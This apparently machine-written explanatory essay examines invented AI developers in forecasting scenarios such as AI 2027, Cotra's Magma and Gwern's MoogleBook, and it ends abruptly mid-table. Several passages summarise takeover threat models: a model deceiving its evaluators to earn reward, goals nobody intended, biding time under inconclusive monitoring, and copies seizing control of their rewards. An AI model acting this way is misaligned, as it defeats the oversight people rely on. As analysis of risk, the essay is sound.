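# Invented AI companies in dated AI scenarios

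## What a stand-in company is and which scenarios use one

A stand-in company is an invented AI developer that takes the place of real ones in a story about how AI may develop. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) introduces one in a bracketed aside, to avoid singling out an existing firm: "we're going to describe a fictional artificial general intelligence company, which we'll call OpenBrain". (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a loose term in the field for AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) The aside's second sentence, which is easy to miss, puts every other developer three to nine months behind OpenBrain. Much of the criticism of the scenario relates to this assumption.

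*AI 2027* is a forecast in the form of a story that five authors published online in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was a computer science student at Harvard. The fifth author, the blogger Scott Alexander, rewrote the material to make it readable. According to his *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, Kokotajlo broke with OpenAI in mid-2024 and then founded the AI Futures Project to produce the scenario. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people.

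The story starts in mid-2025 with clumsy AI agents and moves forward by seasons, then by months. OpenBrain uses each generation of its model to speed up research on the next. Chinese spies steal the second generation, Agent-2, in February 2027. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which does AI research better than any human and has developed goals in training that nobody at the company intended. A memo about this leaks to the New York Times in October, and a committee of executives and government officials has to decide whether to stop using the model. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, and by December 2027 there is an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and humans stay in control. The authors recommend neither ending, and wrote the race ending first because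 it seemed the most plausible to them.

All this makes *AI 2027* a dated scenario, meaning a narrative of how AI may develop in which the author assigns events to particular months or years. Readers can later check those dates against what happened, as Alexander did line by line with "What 2026 Looks Like", a dated scenario that Kokotajlo published as a blog post in 2021. The post placed American chip export controls in mid-2024 and AI beating humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. Alexander thought the post had held up remarkably well overall, though he was by then working with Kokotajlo. Other people had also written concrete scenarios before *AI 2027*. *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025), for example, starts in early 2025 and covers about two years.

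However, the date in such a story is a weaker prediction than it looks. *AI 2027* uses the year its team thought the single most likely for AGI, though their medians were later. While the team was writing, Kokotajlo's median for the start of rapid AI-driven progress moved from 2027 to 2028. Scott Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that they kept 2027 partly "because it would be annoying to change". He suggests reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

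### Four ways to treat a developer

A scenario's author has to decide who trains the dangerous model. That choice affects how much a reader can reasonably infer from the story about the real industry.

The least detailed kind of invented company is a stand-in, defined only by the few assumptions an argument needs. In *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), Cotra argues that the easiest route to very powerful AI probably ends with AI systems taking control from humans. To illustrate this, she imagines a company, Magma, that trains a single model, Alex. She assumes that Magma races ahead, that its training method keeps working at larger scale, and that it takes only basic safety precautions. She says little else about the company. Cotra says that the scenario "in this exact form is very unlikely to come to pass", but that more realism would not change her main conclusions unless it changed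 one of those three assumptions. The absence of investors and named rivals is therefore not an objection to her argument, unless they would have made Magma stop.

The Magma scenario describes what would probably follow if a company like Magma trained a model like the one in the story. It leaves open how likely that condition is. Cotra adopts two of the three assumptions as a starting point for discussion and says she is not asserting them. The scenario also can't be used to date these events, because the story moves faster than she expects events to go.

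OpenBrain is a stand-in that combines traits of several real companies. It calls its document on how models should behave the "Spec", which is OpenAI's term; Anthropic's is "Constitution". By June 2027 the company has a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent, is a similar stand-in. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a note that they consider DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba all to have strong AGI projects, and that they follow a fictional company to avoid picking one.

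A composite represents a scenario's forecast for the front-runner, whichever company that turns out to be. OpenBrain's $35 billion in revenue in 2026 is a guess about how much the leader will earn. Its decision to withhold Agent-2 and let only a small circle of staff and officials know what the model can do is a guess about how a leader would behave under pressure. Neither is a claim about OpenAI or Anthropic in particular. Readers can't infer from OpenBrain whether Google would have kept Agent-2 secret, and the answer might well differ from company to company.

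A stand-in is thinly disguised when readers take it to be one particular real company. MoogleBook is a borderline case between a thin disguise and a composite. In *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (Gwern, 2022), a MoogleBook researcher starts a routine experiment that, by the next day, has released an AI that is breaking into other people's computers. The company's name combines Google and Facebook, which suggests a composite, but readers who know the industry will picture Google. The experiment runs on TPUs, which are Google's chips, and descends from AutoML-Zero, a Google research project. MoogleBook also has a European division, ÜberNous, whose name looks like a play on Google's DeepMind.

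In Gwern's story, an international agreement requires companies to report training runs above a certain size. The researcher's run falls below the limit, which suits him, because a reportable run would mean a month's notice and an ethics board. Because the company is disguised, Gwern can leave open whether this is a criticism of Google's research culture, a criticism of researchers everywhere, or just a joke. A reader can infer little more than that Gwern found the behaviour believable at a company of that sort.

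An author cannot fully control whether a company falls into this category, because that depends on readers. *AI 2027* presents OpenBrain as a composite, not a particular company, but at least one hostile critic has taken it for a thinly disguised OpenAI and read the scenario as a sales pitch, with OpenBrain's projected revenue as the selling point.

The remaining option is to use real names, which *AI 2027* also does for everyone except the leading developers. In one of its notes, annual spending on data centres doubles to $400 billion, "led by Microsoft, Google, and Amazon". In another, Huawei produces two million of its 910C chips. When the text leaves the story to explain the present state of the technology, it names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and it uses invented names only for the future.

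Anyone can check a forecast that names a real company against that company's accounts. The note on data-centre spending also has OpenBrain reaching a valuation of $1 trillion. Readers can check the spending by adding up figures that the three firms publish, but to check the valuation they must first decide which real company to treat as OpenBrain. Google appears in the story as a big spender on data centres, yet through Google DeepMind it is also one of the companies OpenBrain was invented to avoid naming. It is unclear from the text whether the story's Google is among the rivals three to nine months behind.

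Authors can also reuse a scenario with different companies. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) keeps OpenBrain, DeepCent and the 2027 timeline, and adds two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, which enter 2027 only a month behind the leader. These two look more like placeholders than OpenBrain does, because each has the traits the plot needs (NeuroMorph's model excels at coding, and Elaris has a reputation for reliability to protect) and the text links neither to a real firm.

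| Scenario | Year | Invented developers | How many | Dated? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2022 | Magma | 1 | No: "the very near future" | Placeholder |
| Gwern | 2022 | MoogleBook | 1 | No: "A.D. 20XX", then by seconds, hours and days | Composite in name, thin disguise of Google in detail |
| *AI 2027* | 2025 | OpenBrain, DeepCent | 2, plus unnamed rivals | Yes, from mid-2025 | Composites; real names for suppliers and big spenders |
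| AI Futures Project | 2026 | OpenBrain, NeuroMorph, Elaris Labs, DeepCent | 4 | Yes, from January 2027 | Two composites, two nearer to placeholders |

The two undated stories have a single developer and the two dated ones have more, though four stories are too few to prove a pattern. The difference makes sense because Cotra and Gwern are interested in what happens inside one training process, and a second company would only distract from that. In a story dated by month, the speed of events depends on which companies are trying to catch up with which, so the story has to give the rivals at least a position in the race.

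### The AI R&D progress multiplier

In *AI 2027*, each company's speed depends largely on its AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster it makes algorithmic progress with AI help than without it. OpenBrain's multiplier in early 2026 is 1.5, so a year at that rate yields as much algorithmic progress as 78 weeks without AI help.

The multiplier already includes the time that experiments take to run, as well as the thinking and coding. It covers only algorithms, meaning better methods of turning computing power into capability. The authors attribute about half of current AI progress to algorithms and the rest to more computing power, which AI researchers inside a company do not speed up in the same way. If the two contribute equally and only algorithms accelerate, a multiplier of *m* raises the overall pace by a factor of (*m* + 1)/2. The authors round this down to roughly 2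 for a multiplier of 4 and about 5 for a multiplier of 10.

| Point in the story | Leader's multiplier | Overall speed-up, (*m* + 1)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| January 2027 | 3 | 2 |
| March 2027 | 4 | 2.5 |
| June 2027 | 10 | 5.5 |
| August 2027 | 25 | 13 |
| September 2027 | 50 | 25.5 |

Labour grows much faster than these figures do. In March 2027 OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at 30 times human speed, but its multiplier is still only 4. "AI 2027" attributes this to bottlenecks and diminishing returns from adding coders. By September the main constraint is the supply of computing power for experiments.

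The multiplier is also relative, and large values cannot last. For example, suppose ordinary human research halves the cost of training a model of GPT-4's class every year, and the multiplier then jumps to 100. The cost now halves every 3.65 days. But if human researchers would have hit hard limits after five to ten years, the AI-assisted company gets the same five to ten halvings in 18 to 37 days and then hits the same limits.

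Outsiders would struggle to measure how much AI speeds up research at a real company, because they would have to compare it with the same company working without AI, which nobody can observe. AI 2027 stipulates the value instead. It needs a separate value for each company, since the benefit goes to whoever can run the best model. In early 2026, OpenBrain's executives worry that the theft of Agent-1 would speed up Chinese research by nearly 50%, about the same gain OpenBrain has at the time. In August 2027, when OpenBrain is keeping its best systems in-house and DeepCent is working from stolen Agent-2 weights, the research speed multiplier is 25 for the US and 10 for China.

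## Deciding whether to name real companies

*AI 2027* invents OpenBrain and DeepCent to avoid singling out a real company, and gives no other reason. It does not elaborate, but a real company would have reason to object to the story. AI safety researchers have worried for years that a developer might use AI to speed up its own research out of public view. In the story, OpenBrain uses this danger as an excuse to tell the public less. Several spies also work on its secret model, many of them under coercion. If *AI 2027* had called the company "Anthropic", it would have accused a real company of bad faith and poor vetting only because that company might be ahead in 2027.

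In Jasmine Sun's interview *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (2025), Kokotajlo said that most fiction is dangerous to learn from because its writers aren't trying to represent reality correctly. *AI 2027*, by contrast, was meant to give a best guess at each step about what would happen next. By that standard an invented company needs some defence, since Kokotajlo and his co-authors knew when they wrote the story that no such company existed. The best defence is probably that the name OpenBrain leaves a fact out without getting one wrong. Readers learn nothing false if they take it to mean "whichever company is ahead", though they might if they take it to mean OpenAI.

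### Other possible reasons

The team may have had further reasons for inventing companies. The reasons below are inferred from how the team works and what its members have said about other things.

The most obvious reason to invent a company is that nobody knew in April 2025 which one would be ahead in 2027. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same team named a politician they were just as unsure about. Kokotajlo told Sun that the story has Vice President Vance win the 2028 election, although the team was not confident that Vance would even run. They asked people in Washington, found that nobody knew, and went with a best guess. He then had to add that people shouldn't read too much into it. A wrong guess about the election does little harm to the story, but a wrong guess about the leading company would show up in almost every paragraph.

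An author can gain by leaving the leading company unnamed. Suppose any of five companies might lead, and the author wants to write that the leader hides its best model for six months.

| Company | Chance that it leads | Chance that it hides the model if it leads | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 80% | 24% |
| B | 25% | 20% | 5% |
| C | 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
| D | 15% | 20% | 3% |
| E | 5% | 20% | 1% |
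| Any of the five | 100% | 45.5% | 45.5% |

A story in which company A leads and hides its model has a 24% chance of being right on this point. If the story uses an invented company instead, and readers take it to mean whichever company leads, the chance is 45.5%. The second version is more likely to be right only because it claims less, not because its author knows more about the industry.

An invented name may also keep readers' attention on the mechanism. While he was at OpenAI, Kokotajlo wrote a private scenario and noticed that once one company pulls ahead and starts to automate its research, the companies a few months behind have a reason to raise loud concerns about safety and ask for regulation. This would apply to any company in that position. If the scenario says that OpenAI falls behind Google and starts asking for regulation, readers will argue about whether OpenAI is sincere.

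The team did something similar with politicians in its next big scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which recommends a policy, whereas *AI 2027* made a prediction. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that the scenario's 2028 presidential candidates debate a flowchart of options for dealing with AI. The scenario doesn't say who wins, but the winner carries out the policy they argued for. The team may have left out the name so that a future president of either party could use the plan.

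Another possible motive is to keep good relations with the companies. Dozens of technical experts commented on drafts of *AI 2027*, and some of them probably worked for those companies. Kokotajlo also told Sun that many company staff expect something like *AI 2027* to happen but are too busy building it to write about it, and that he wishes they would. It would be harder to ask them to if the scenario had named their employer as the company that loses control of its AI.

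However, Kokotajlo does not otherwise seem anxious to keep the companies happy. He is best known outside OpenAI for refusing to sign its non-disparagement agreement. In the Lawfare interview he names OpenAI and Anthropic throughout, and he cites a blog post by Anthropic's chief executive as a reason for China and Russia to be nervous. Diplomacy probably played little or no part in the choice of an invented name.

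Under US defamation law, a company that sues over a story has to show that the story is "of and concerning" it, and changing the company's name does not necessarily prevent that. In *Bindrim v. Mitchell* (1979), a psychologist who ran nude group therapy sued over a novel that featured a therapist with a different name and appearance. A California appeal court sided with him. It asked whether a reasonable reader would understand the character to be the real man, acting as described, and upheld the finding that some would.

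An invented name protects an author less if readers can tell who is meant. Being about the future protects a dated scenario much better. A defamatory statement has to be a false statement of fact, and a guess in 2025 about what a company will do in 2027 is not normally a statement of fact. A company as prominent as OpenAI would probably also have to prove that the writers knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. In any case, *AI 2027* includes real embarrassments, such as the time Google's Gemini told a user to die. Its writers may have thought about libel, but the law gave them little reason to invent a company.

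### The case for using real names

After the AI Futures Project published its scenario with four invented companies in January 2026, a reader suggested in the comments that the next step should be to name real ones. The reader thought it had made sense to put off the question at first, but said everybody knows which American companies are at the frontier: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and possibly Meta, which the reader gave about a 5% chance of ending up in the lead. The reader argued that each has behaved differently so far, so there should be five forecasts, one for each possible leader, but admitted that this might seem gauche.

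The table above shows what the five forecasts would add. Someone who has read only about an invented leader would put the chance that the leader hides its model at 45.5%, whichever real company gets ahead. Someone with the five forecasts can raise that to 80% if company A takes the lead, or lower it to 20% if company B does. Most of what the author knows about secrecy is in these differences between companies, which the invented company averages away. The benefit depends on the companies differing in ways that matter to the plot. If every company in the table had a 45.5% chance of hiding its model, the five forecasts would be the same on this point, and the author might as well write one.

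The other difficulty is the amount of work. The reader pointed out that the details might also depend on which companies are second, third and fourth. With five companies, there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 120 ways to fill the first four places. The reader also asked what happens if some companies merge, for example if Google takes the lead and Anthropic and xAI combine while OpenAI stays independent. *AI 2027* covers one ordering. Kokotajlo gave Sun estimates of the work it took, ranging from five people for a bit more than half a year to five people for a whole year, or about two and a half to five person-years. Five forecasts at the same level of detail would take between 12 and 25 person-years. Outside contributors might not help much either. The team ran a contest for alternative scenarios and got about 15 entries, most of which Kokotajlo thought were poor.

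But the forecasts don't all have to be that detailed. In the team's scenario-writing exercises, people get three hours to write a scenario and then an hour to read each other's. Five people could cover the five possible leaders in an afternoon, though not well. Kokotajlo also encourages people to take *AI 2027* as given up to the point where they disagree and to write only what follows. An author could do the same for companies by writing one shared story up to the leader's first hard decision, then a short branch for each company. The team treats the companies separately in its wargames, so it presumably has some of the material already.

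A reader went some way towards this by building a web page that collects the team's scenarios and lets visitors choose who is in the lead on 1 January 2027. The 2026 scenario's author liked the page but doubted that such a structured tool could include stories from many people, because they think about AI in very different ways. The author told someone else that most of the scenario's value was in raising considerations and sketching a general trajectory. Invented companies are enough for that, but not for someone who has to decide how to deal with Google.

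A more hostile critic, writing in August 2025, has a different argument for real names. *AI 2027* discusses at some length how a company or its leaders might use AI to seize power. The critic argues that if a writer thought Google was planning to take over the world, this would be more important to say than almost anything else about Google, and it would be very odd to put it in a story about a company that doesn't exist. I don't think this argument works against *AI 2027*, which makes no such claim about any particular company. But it is a good argument against an author who has evidence about a real company and disguises the company.

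Naming real companies that have shareholders carries an additional risk. When investors take a scenario seriously, a company named in it might well blame it for a fall in its share price. Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, from February 2026, names real firms. The Information, a technology news outlet, called it a work of fiction but found it unsurprising that people had taken it so seriously, because investors have made an enormous bet on AI and have too little information about how it is going.

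Such a claim would be hard to check. Suppose the firm's shares fall by 6% on the day, and those of similar firms that the story doesn't name fall by 4%. The story might have hurt the whole sector, but being named accounts for at most about two percentage points of the fall. Even that is probably an overestimate, because an author will tend to pick the firms that look most exposed to AI, and their shares would fall furthest on any bad news about it.

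Kokotajlo recommended Rudolf Laine's *The History of the Future* to Sun because it goes period by period and covers politics, ordinary life, the technology and how the AIs get their goals. He didn't mention whether the companies are real, so his idea of a good scenario doesn't settle whether to name real ones.

### Whether readers see through OpenBrain

The same critic calls OpenBrain a lightly fictionalised OpenAI, and *AI 2027* gives readers plenty of reasons to think so, including the name. A chart of computing power puts OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4 in a row with OpenBrain's Agent-1, as if the same company had made all three. The box on how OpenBrain trains its models opens with a quotation from OpenAI. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain OpenBrain's alignment team by reference to OpenAI's former Superalignment team, and use OpenAI's o1 to judge how far behind DeepSeek is.

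AI 2027 also alludes to Anthropic, though less obviously. The staff with access to Agent-2 include 15 people from "Preparedness- or RSP-type teams". Preparedness is OpenAI's term, and RSP stands for Responsible Scaling Policy, which is Anthropic's term.

Readers have interpreted the name OpenBrain differently. One podcast introduced it as a fictional composite of the leading companies, as the authors intended. Another reader thought a critic had misread the name, perhaps on purpose, but agreed that casual readers could easily make the same mistake. These reactions are too few to show how most people read it.

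The critic also argues that the story is in effect a pitch to OpenAI's investors. As of August 2025, OpenAI had lost about $5 billion in 2024, was on course to lose $8 billion in 2025, and was trying to raise $40 billion, enough to cover five years of losses at the 2025 rate. To justify the money, OpenAI needed investors to believe that its research would soon produce something far more profitable than a chatbot. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is worth $8 trillion by October 2027 and has annualized revenue of $191 billion. It is also a few months ahead of everybody else, a claim that investors would want to hear and that is almost impossible to disprove.

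The critic does not accuse Kokotajlo of doing this deliberately, but suggests that he kept OpenAI's view of the world after he left the company.

The critic is wrong that DeepCent is the only competitor in the story. By early 2026 several rival models match or beat OpenBrain's Agent-0, and OpenBrain is racing American companies as well as China. Kokotajlo and Lifland also deny the motive, writing that they have no desire to hype AI and hope that what they depict does not come to pass. We would expect them to write this either way, so the plot is better evidence. A company seeking $40 billion would surely have left out the part where OpenBrain loses control of its own product.

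Kokotajlo has said he disagrees with most of the critique, though he had not finished reading it at the time, and he praised the critic for reading the whole scenario carefully. The two interpret the slowdown ending differently. In it, the President uses the Defense Production Act (DPA), a law that lets him direct private industry for national defence, to shut down the AGI projects of the five American companies trailing OpenBrain, and most of their computing power goes to OpenBrain. The critic sees this as a wonderful deal for OpenAI. Kokotajlo says the ending is meant to show an incompetent government captured by corporate lobbyists and chief executives.

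He takes the worry about investors more seriously than this suggests. He told Sun, though not in response to this critic, that AI companies might put *AI 2027* in their pitch decks and use it to justify cutting corners on safety, and that this keeps him up at night a bit. He argues that the companies would otherwise find another excuse, and that the public needs to know where things are heading. He compares keeping quiet to not telling passengers that their bus is heading for a cliff, for fear that the driver will speed up.

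This is a reasonable defence of publishing the scenario, but not of the name OpenBrain. Any company that thinks it is in the lead can tell investors that it is OpenBrain. This is easiest for OpenAI, because some readers already have it in mind. A name that didn't resemble any real company's and a chart that kept OpenAI's models apart from the invented ones would have made this harder, with little extra effort.

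A reader who went through the critique line by line thought the story would work just as well if OpenBrain were a different company. The critic replied that the story would look very different in places with Google in the lead, because Google would be more likely to use a much better model internally and less likely to sell it directly to the public. If that is right, OpenBrain is closer to OpenAI than the authors intended, despite its invented name.

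### When to invent and when to name

An author deciding whether to name a real company can replace the invented one with Google, then with Anthropic, and check whether the next event in the story would still happen. If it would, the author loses nothing by using an invented name and avoids accusing a real company. In AI 2027, the theft of Agent-2 from OpenBrain would probably still happen, since Chinese intelligence would want the best model whichever company had trained it.

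If the next event depends on which real company the invented one stands for, the invented name hides a forecast that the author ought to make. The release of Agent-1-mini in late 2026 may be an example, if the critic is right about Google. In such cases the author would do better to name the companies and write a branch for each, or at least for the most likely few. In the table above, there is an 80% chance that the leader is company A, B or C.

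Real names are also more useful early in a story than late. *AI 2027* describes its forecast up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, because it mostly extends existing trends. An author with that much confidence about the next year or so can usually say which companies the trends involve. For later years, an invented leader is more honest unless the author is prepared to write separate branches for different real leaders. An author with evidence of wrongdoing at a real company should name the company whatever the date, and should check the evidence as carefully as a journalist would.

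## Giving the invented company its properties

Cotra gave her invented company, Magma, only the properties that her argument about AI takeover needs, which makes it easier for a critic to see which assumptions to attack. Kokotajlo and his co-authors gave theirs, OpenBrain, a headcount, a security rating, a rulebook for its models and a team working on alignment, which means getting an AI to have the goals its developers intended. These details make OpenBrain easier to picture, but they also give its authors many more ways to be wrong.

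### What Cotra assumes about Magma

Cotra names her three assumptions "HFDT scales far", "racing forward" and "naive safety effort".

Magma trains its model, Alex, using human feedback on diverse tasks (HFDT). Magma first trains a neural network to predict what comes next in text, video and other data, and then to imitate what a person would do at a computer. After that, Alex practises on a wide range of tasks, such as solving maths puzzles, writing software and giving business advice. Each attempt earns a numerical reward, and the training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. People set many of the rewards themselves, though they may use a game score or an automatic test instead of their own judgement. Developers already used all these methods in 2022, on smaller models and easier tasks. Cotra assumes that Magma can keep scaling them up until Alex can do frontier scientific research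 on its own. She finds this plausible enough to explore, but doesn't defend it.

"Racing forward" means that Magma tries to build the most powerful model it can instead of stopping at a very useful one, and continues past the point where copies of Alex could together defeat humanity if they wanted to.

The "naive safety effort" is more substantial than it sounds. Magma doesn't want Alex to lie, steal or break the law. If researchers catch Alex deceiving someone, they work out what in the training might have encouraged it, change the examples or the rewards, train Alex again and test it on examples they had held back. Cotra expects that eventually no test Magma can devise will show Alex doing anything wrong. But Magma takes no special precautions against a model that behaves well only to pass the tests.

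Her argument then has five steps, which depend on the assumptions in different ways.

| Step | What happens | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Magma trains Alex to be competent and to behave well in tests | HFDT as the method; naive safety effort |
| 2 | Alex learns to cope with new situations and make creative long-term plans | HFDT scales far; racing forward, because Magma wants a model that can plan |
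| 3 | Alex understands that it is a model in training, and what its evaluators are like | Mostly step 2; a company that races forward also won't hide this information from Alex |
| 4 | Alex learns to look good to its evaluators, even where this means deceiving them | Step 3; naive safety effort |
| 5 | After Magma deploys many copies of Alex, they take control | All three assumptions |

Cotra treats steps 1 and 2 as premises and argues that the rest would follow by default.

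Step 4 is the least obvious. Suppose Magma gives Alex 10,000 tasks worth one point each. On 9,990 of them, an honest answer gets the point. On the other ten, the evaluators are mistaken and give the point only to an answer that agrees with them. An honest Alex scores 9,990, and an Alex that tells the evaluators what they want to hear scores 10,000. If Magma finds and corrects eight of the ten mistakes, the honest Alex still scores two points lower. If Magma corrects all ten, the two strategies tie, so the scores still don't favour honesty. Cotra thinks that removing every such case would take very clever training, extraordinary caution or both, which is more than a naive safety effort provides.

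Some people have suggested to Cotra that honesty might be especially simple for a network to learn, so training would settle on it even if it scored a few points lower. She finds this unconvincing and thinks it would be dangerous to rely on it. Someone convinced by it can reject her conclusion without disputing her assumptions about Magma, because the disagreement is about how neural networks learn.

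In step 5, copies of Alex do research much faster than people can follow. Magma's staff end up rewarding them for crude results, such as whether profits are going up. At some point, Alex can get more reward by seizing control of the rewards than by continuing to please people. Cotra thinks an Alex with some other goal would probably also want to escape human control. If Magma is making a naive safety effort and catches Alex trying too early, it gives Alex a large negative reward and carries on. Cotra expects this to teach Alex to be more patient.

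Magma has so few properties that a reader can easily see what changing one would do. If Magma stops at a model too weak to overpower anyone, Alex may still deceive its evaluators, but Cotra compares the harm to what advertisers and office politicians already do. If the training recipe doesn't scale, Alex never becomes a good enough planner to be dangerous. If Magma goes beyond naive safety, perhaps by rewarding Alex for what its internal computations show and not just for how its answers look, step 4 might fail. Cotra thinks such methods could be safer, but in 2022 nobody had used them successfully on a leading model.

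Cotra also makes some assumptions purely to keep the story simple. Magma trains Alex from scratch in one giant run, keeps it in the lab until it is ready, and releases it into a world that earlier AI hasn't changed much. Cotra doesn't expect any of this, and her best guess is that developers will improve their models over many years while the public uses them, with no clear line between training and release.

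Cotra is probably right that more realism wouldn't change her main conclusions, as long as Magma's safety effort stays naive. A gradual release would give Magma more warnings and more time, but a company that responds to every warning with another negative reward would gain little from them. A more careful company might gain a lot, so the simplifications become a problem if another author borrows Magma and makes it more careful.

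### Four companies called Magma

Several authors have done this. Holden Karnofsky, then Cotra's colleague, used Magma in a series on what he calls nearcasting, which means working out what people should do about very powerful AI, assuming it arrives in a world much like today's. In *Nearcast-based "deployment problem" analysis*, Magma still uses Cotra's training method and has good reason to think that within a year it can build transformative AI, which is AI powerful enough to change the world enormously by speeding up science and technology. But Karnofsky also gives Magma between six months and two years to make its AI safer before there is much chance that someone else deploys a comparable system.

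Karnofsky also assumes that Magma is a "good actor", meaning it does what it can to bring about a good long-run outcome for humanity. The only other main character is IAIA, an invented international agency that keeps track of AI projects and tries to stop the dangerous ones. He expects there to be more than two important actors, but uses two because readers can mostly work out from them what he would want everyone else to do.

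The range of six months to two years makes a big difference to what Magma can do. If its extra safety work takes 12 months, Magma can finish within two years with a year to spare, but with only six months it has to either deploy an AI it has only half checked or risk letting a less careful company go first. The range also leaves open whether the rivals are slow because they are far behind Magma or because they are nearly as capable but just as careful. Karnofsky suggests that Magma could reduce the pressure to race by making deals with other companies, including mergers, and such deals would presumably be easier to make with careful rivals.

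Karnofsky explains in a note that the situation could outlast this window and go on for more than two years, because Magma will try to stay ahead of other developers. Using his figures to date the arrival of transformative AI at other companies would be a misreading.

Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025) gives its invented company, Magma, the sole aim of minimising extreme risks from AI, so safety and profit conflict only where profit helps with safety. In Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems*, "MAGMA" is just a generic frontier AI company that might adopt a policy on when it will tell its AI systems the truth.

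| Author | What Magma is like | What the author uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Races forward and takes only basic precautions against takeover | To work out what happens without special safety measures |
| Karnofsky | Careful and well-meaning, with six months to two years before others deploy | To work out what a responsible leader should do |
| Clymer | Cares only about minimising extreme risk | To plan for such a developer |
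| Forethought | Unspecified | To fill in the company's name in a draft policy |

Someone who cites "Magma" without saying which one can therefore combine claims about different companies. For example, they might cite Cotra to argue that Magma is likely to lose control of its AI, then cite Karnofsky to argue that Magma should use its lead to protect the world from less careful developers. But Cotra's Magma isn't careful, and it is unclear whether it has a lead. Nothing she writes shows that Karnofsky's Magma would lose control.

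Only some of Cotra's claims apply to all these companies. Her argument that Alex would understand its own training depends mostly on how capable Alex is, so it probably applies to a careful Magma too. Her argument that a failed takeover attempt would lead to a more patient Alex depends on what Magma does next, so it doesn't apply to a Magma that catches Alex and shuts it down.

People can still disagree about Magma after its properties are fixed. Two researchers who extended Karnofsky's analysis estimated the chance that his Magma would avoid an existential catastrophe caused by AI, one at 25% and the other at 56%. If one of them had meant Cotra's Magma instead, readers couldn't easily tell how much of the gap came from disagreement about AI and how much from having two companies in mind.

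The careful Magma is also convenient for real companies, because any company that thinks of itself as responsible can read Karnofsky's advice as advice to itself, including the parts about staying ahead of more dangerous developers. But he starts by assuming that Magma is a good actor, and his analysis doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular company is one. An author who borrows Magma should say in a sentence what it wants, how careful it is and how long it has, or give the company a new name.

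### Where OpenBrain's traits come from

A composite such as OpenBrain needs a longer description. *AI 2027* lists "experience at OpenAI" among the things that informed the scenario, along with trend extrapolations, wargames and expert feedback. The text gives a source for only some of OpenBrain's traits, which is not enough to trace all of them to OpenAI.

| Trait | Source given in *AI 2027* or its notes | Likely source where the text gives none |
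|---|---|---|
| A written Spec for its models | OpenAI's name for such a document | – |
| Its alignment plan | Leike and Sutskever (2023) | – |
| About 3,000 staff in early 2026 | None | Probably OpenAI |
| Security at RAND's level 2 in early 2026 | RAND for the scale, not for the rating | Fast-growing tech companies in general |
| A silo of 200 staff, 10 of them on alignment | None | The authors' judgement |
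| A chief executive whom staff protests help to keep in office | None | Possibly OpenAI in November 2023 |

The Spec is a list of goals and rules that OpenBrain trains its models to follow. For Agent-1, it combines vague goals, such as helping the user and not breaking the law, with many specific dos and don'ts. AIs help to train the model until it has memorised the Spec and can reason about it. Only the name is particular to OpenAI. The Spec matters to the story because OpenBrain can't check whether its models have really adopted it, and a different name wouldn't change that.

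The origin of the alignment plan is clearer. OpenBrain follows the "playbook" of Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led the Superalignment team that OpenAI set up in 2023 to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. The plan has three steps: OpenBrain uses existing methods to get Agent-3 to adopt the Spec, monitors Agent-3 to check that this has worked, and then uses Agent-3 to help align the next generation. By April 2027, the first step has partly succeeded. Agent-3 isn't plotting against OpenBrain, but it tends to produce whatever looks good to the company. The monitoring is inconclusive because Agent-3's behaviour fits several explanations, including that it is biding its time, but OpenBrain goes on to the third step anyway.

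*AI 2027* forecasts that the leading company in 2027 will still be using a plan that OpenAI published in 2023. That is a risky forecast for a composite company, because a different company might have a different plan, and even OpenAI might have changed its mind by then. But using AI to help align later AI is not an idea unique to OpenAI, so Kokotajlo and Lifland could have described OpenBrain's plan without naming anyone. Readers would then have had less reason to take OpenBrain for OpenAI, but would have found it harder to look up the plan and judge whether it might work.

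The scenario gives no source for its figure of 3,000 staff. The number is far too small for Google and seems roughly right for OpenAI at the time the scenario came out, so OpenAI is the most likely model. In the scenario's October 2027, White House officials consider replacing OpenBrain's chief executive with someone they trust, but back off when employees protest. Any real model for this is more speculative, but it resembles the events of November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and brought him back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. The authors may have had this in mind, or they may think that employees at any AI company have a lot of power over who runs it.

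OpenBrain's security matters more to the plot. AI 2027 rates it on a scale from a 2024 report by RAND, an American think tank, on protecting model weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model). At level 2, a company can keep out only low-priority attacks from capable hacking groups. Level 3 also protects it from insiders and the best criminal gangs, and levels 4 and 5 are for attacks by states. OpenBrain starts 2026 at level 2 and reaches level 3 by the middle of the year, but that isn't enough to stop thieves from using an insider's credentials to steal Agent-2.

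Kokotajlo and Lifland explain the low rating without making OpenBrain unusually careless. About 5% of its staff work on security, which would be 150 people out of 3,000, and they are very good at it, but the company mostly blocks them from doing anything that would slow down research. This is a sensible way to give a composite a weakness, because the weakness comes from a race that all the leading companies are in, so an author doesn't need to know which of them the composite will turn out to be.

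The silo is the group of people who know what Agent-2 can do in January 2027. A note breaks down its 200 OpenBrain members.

| Group | People | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
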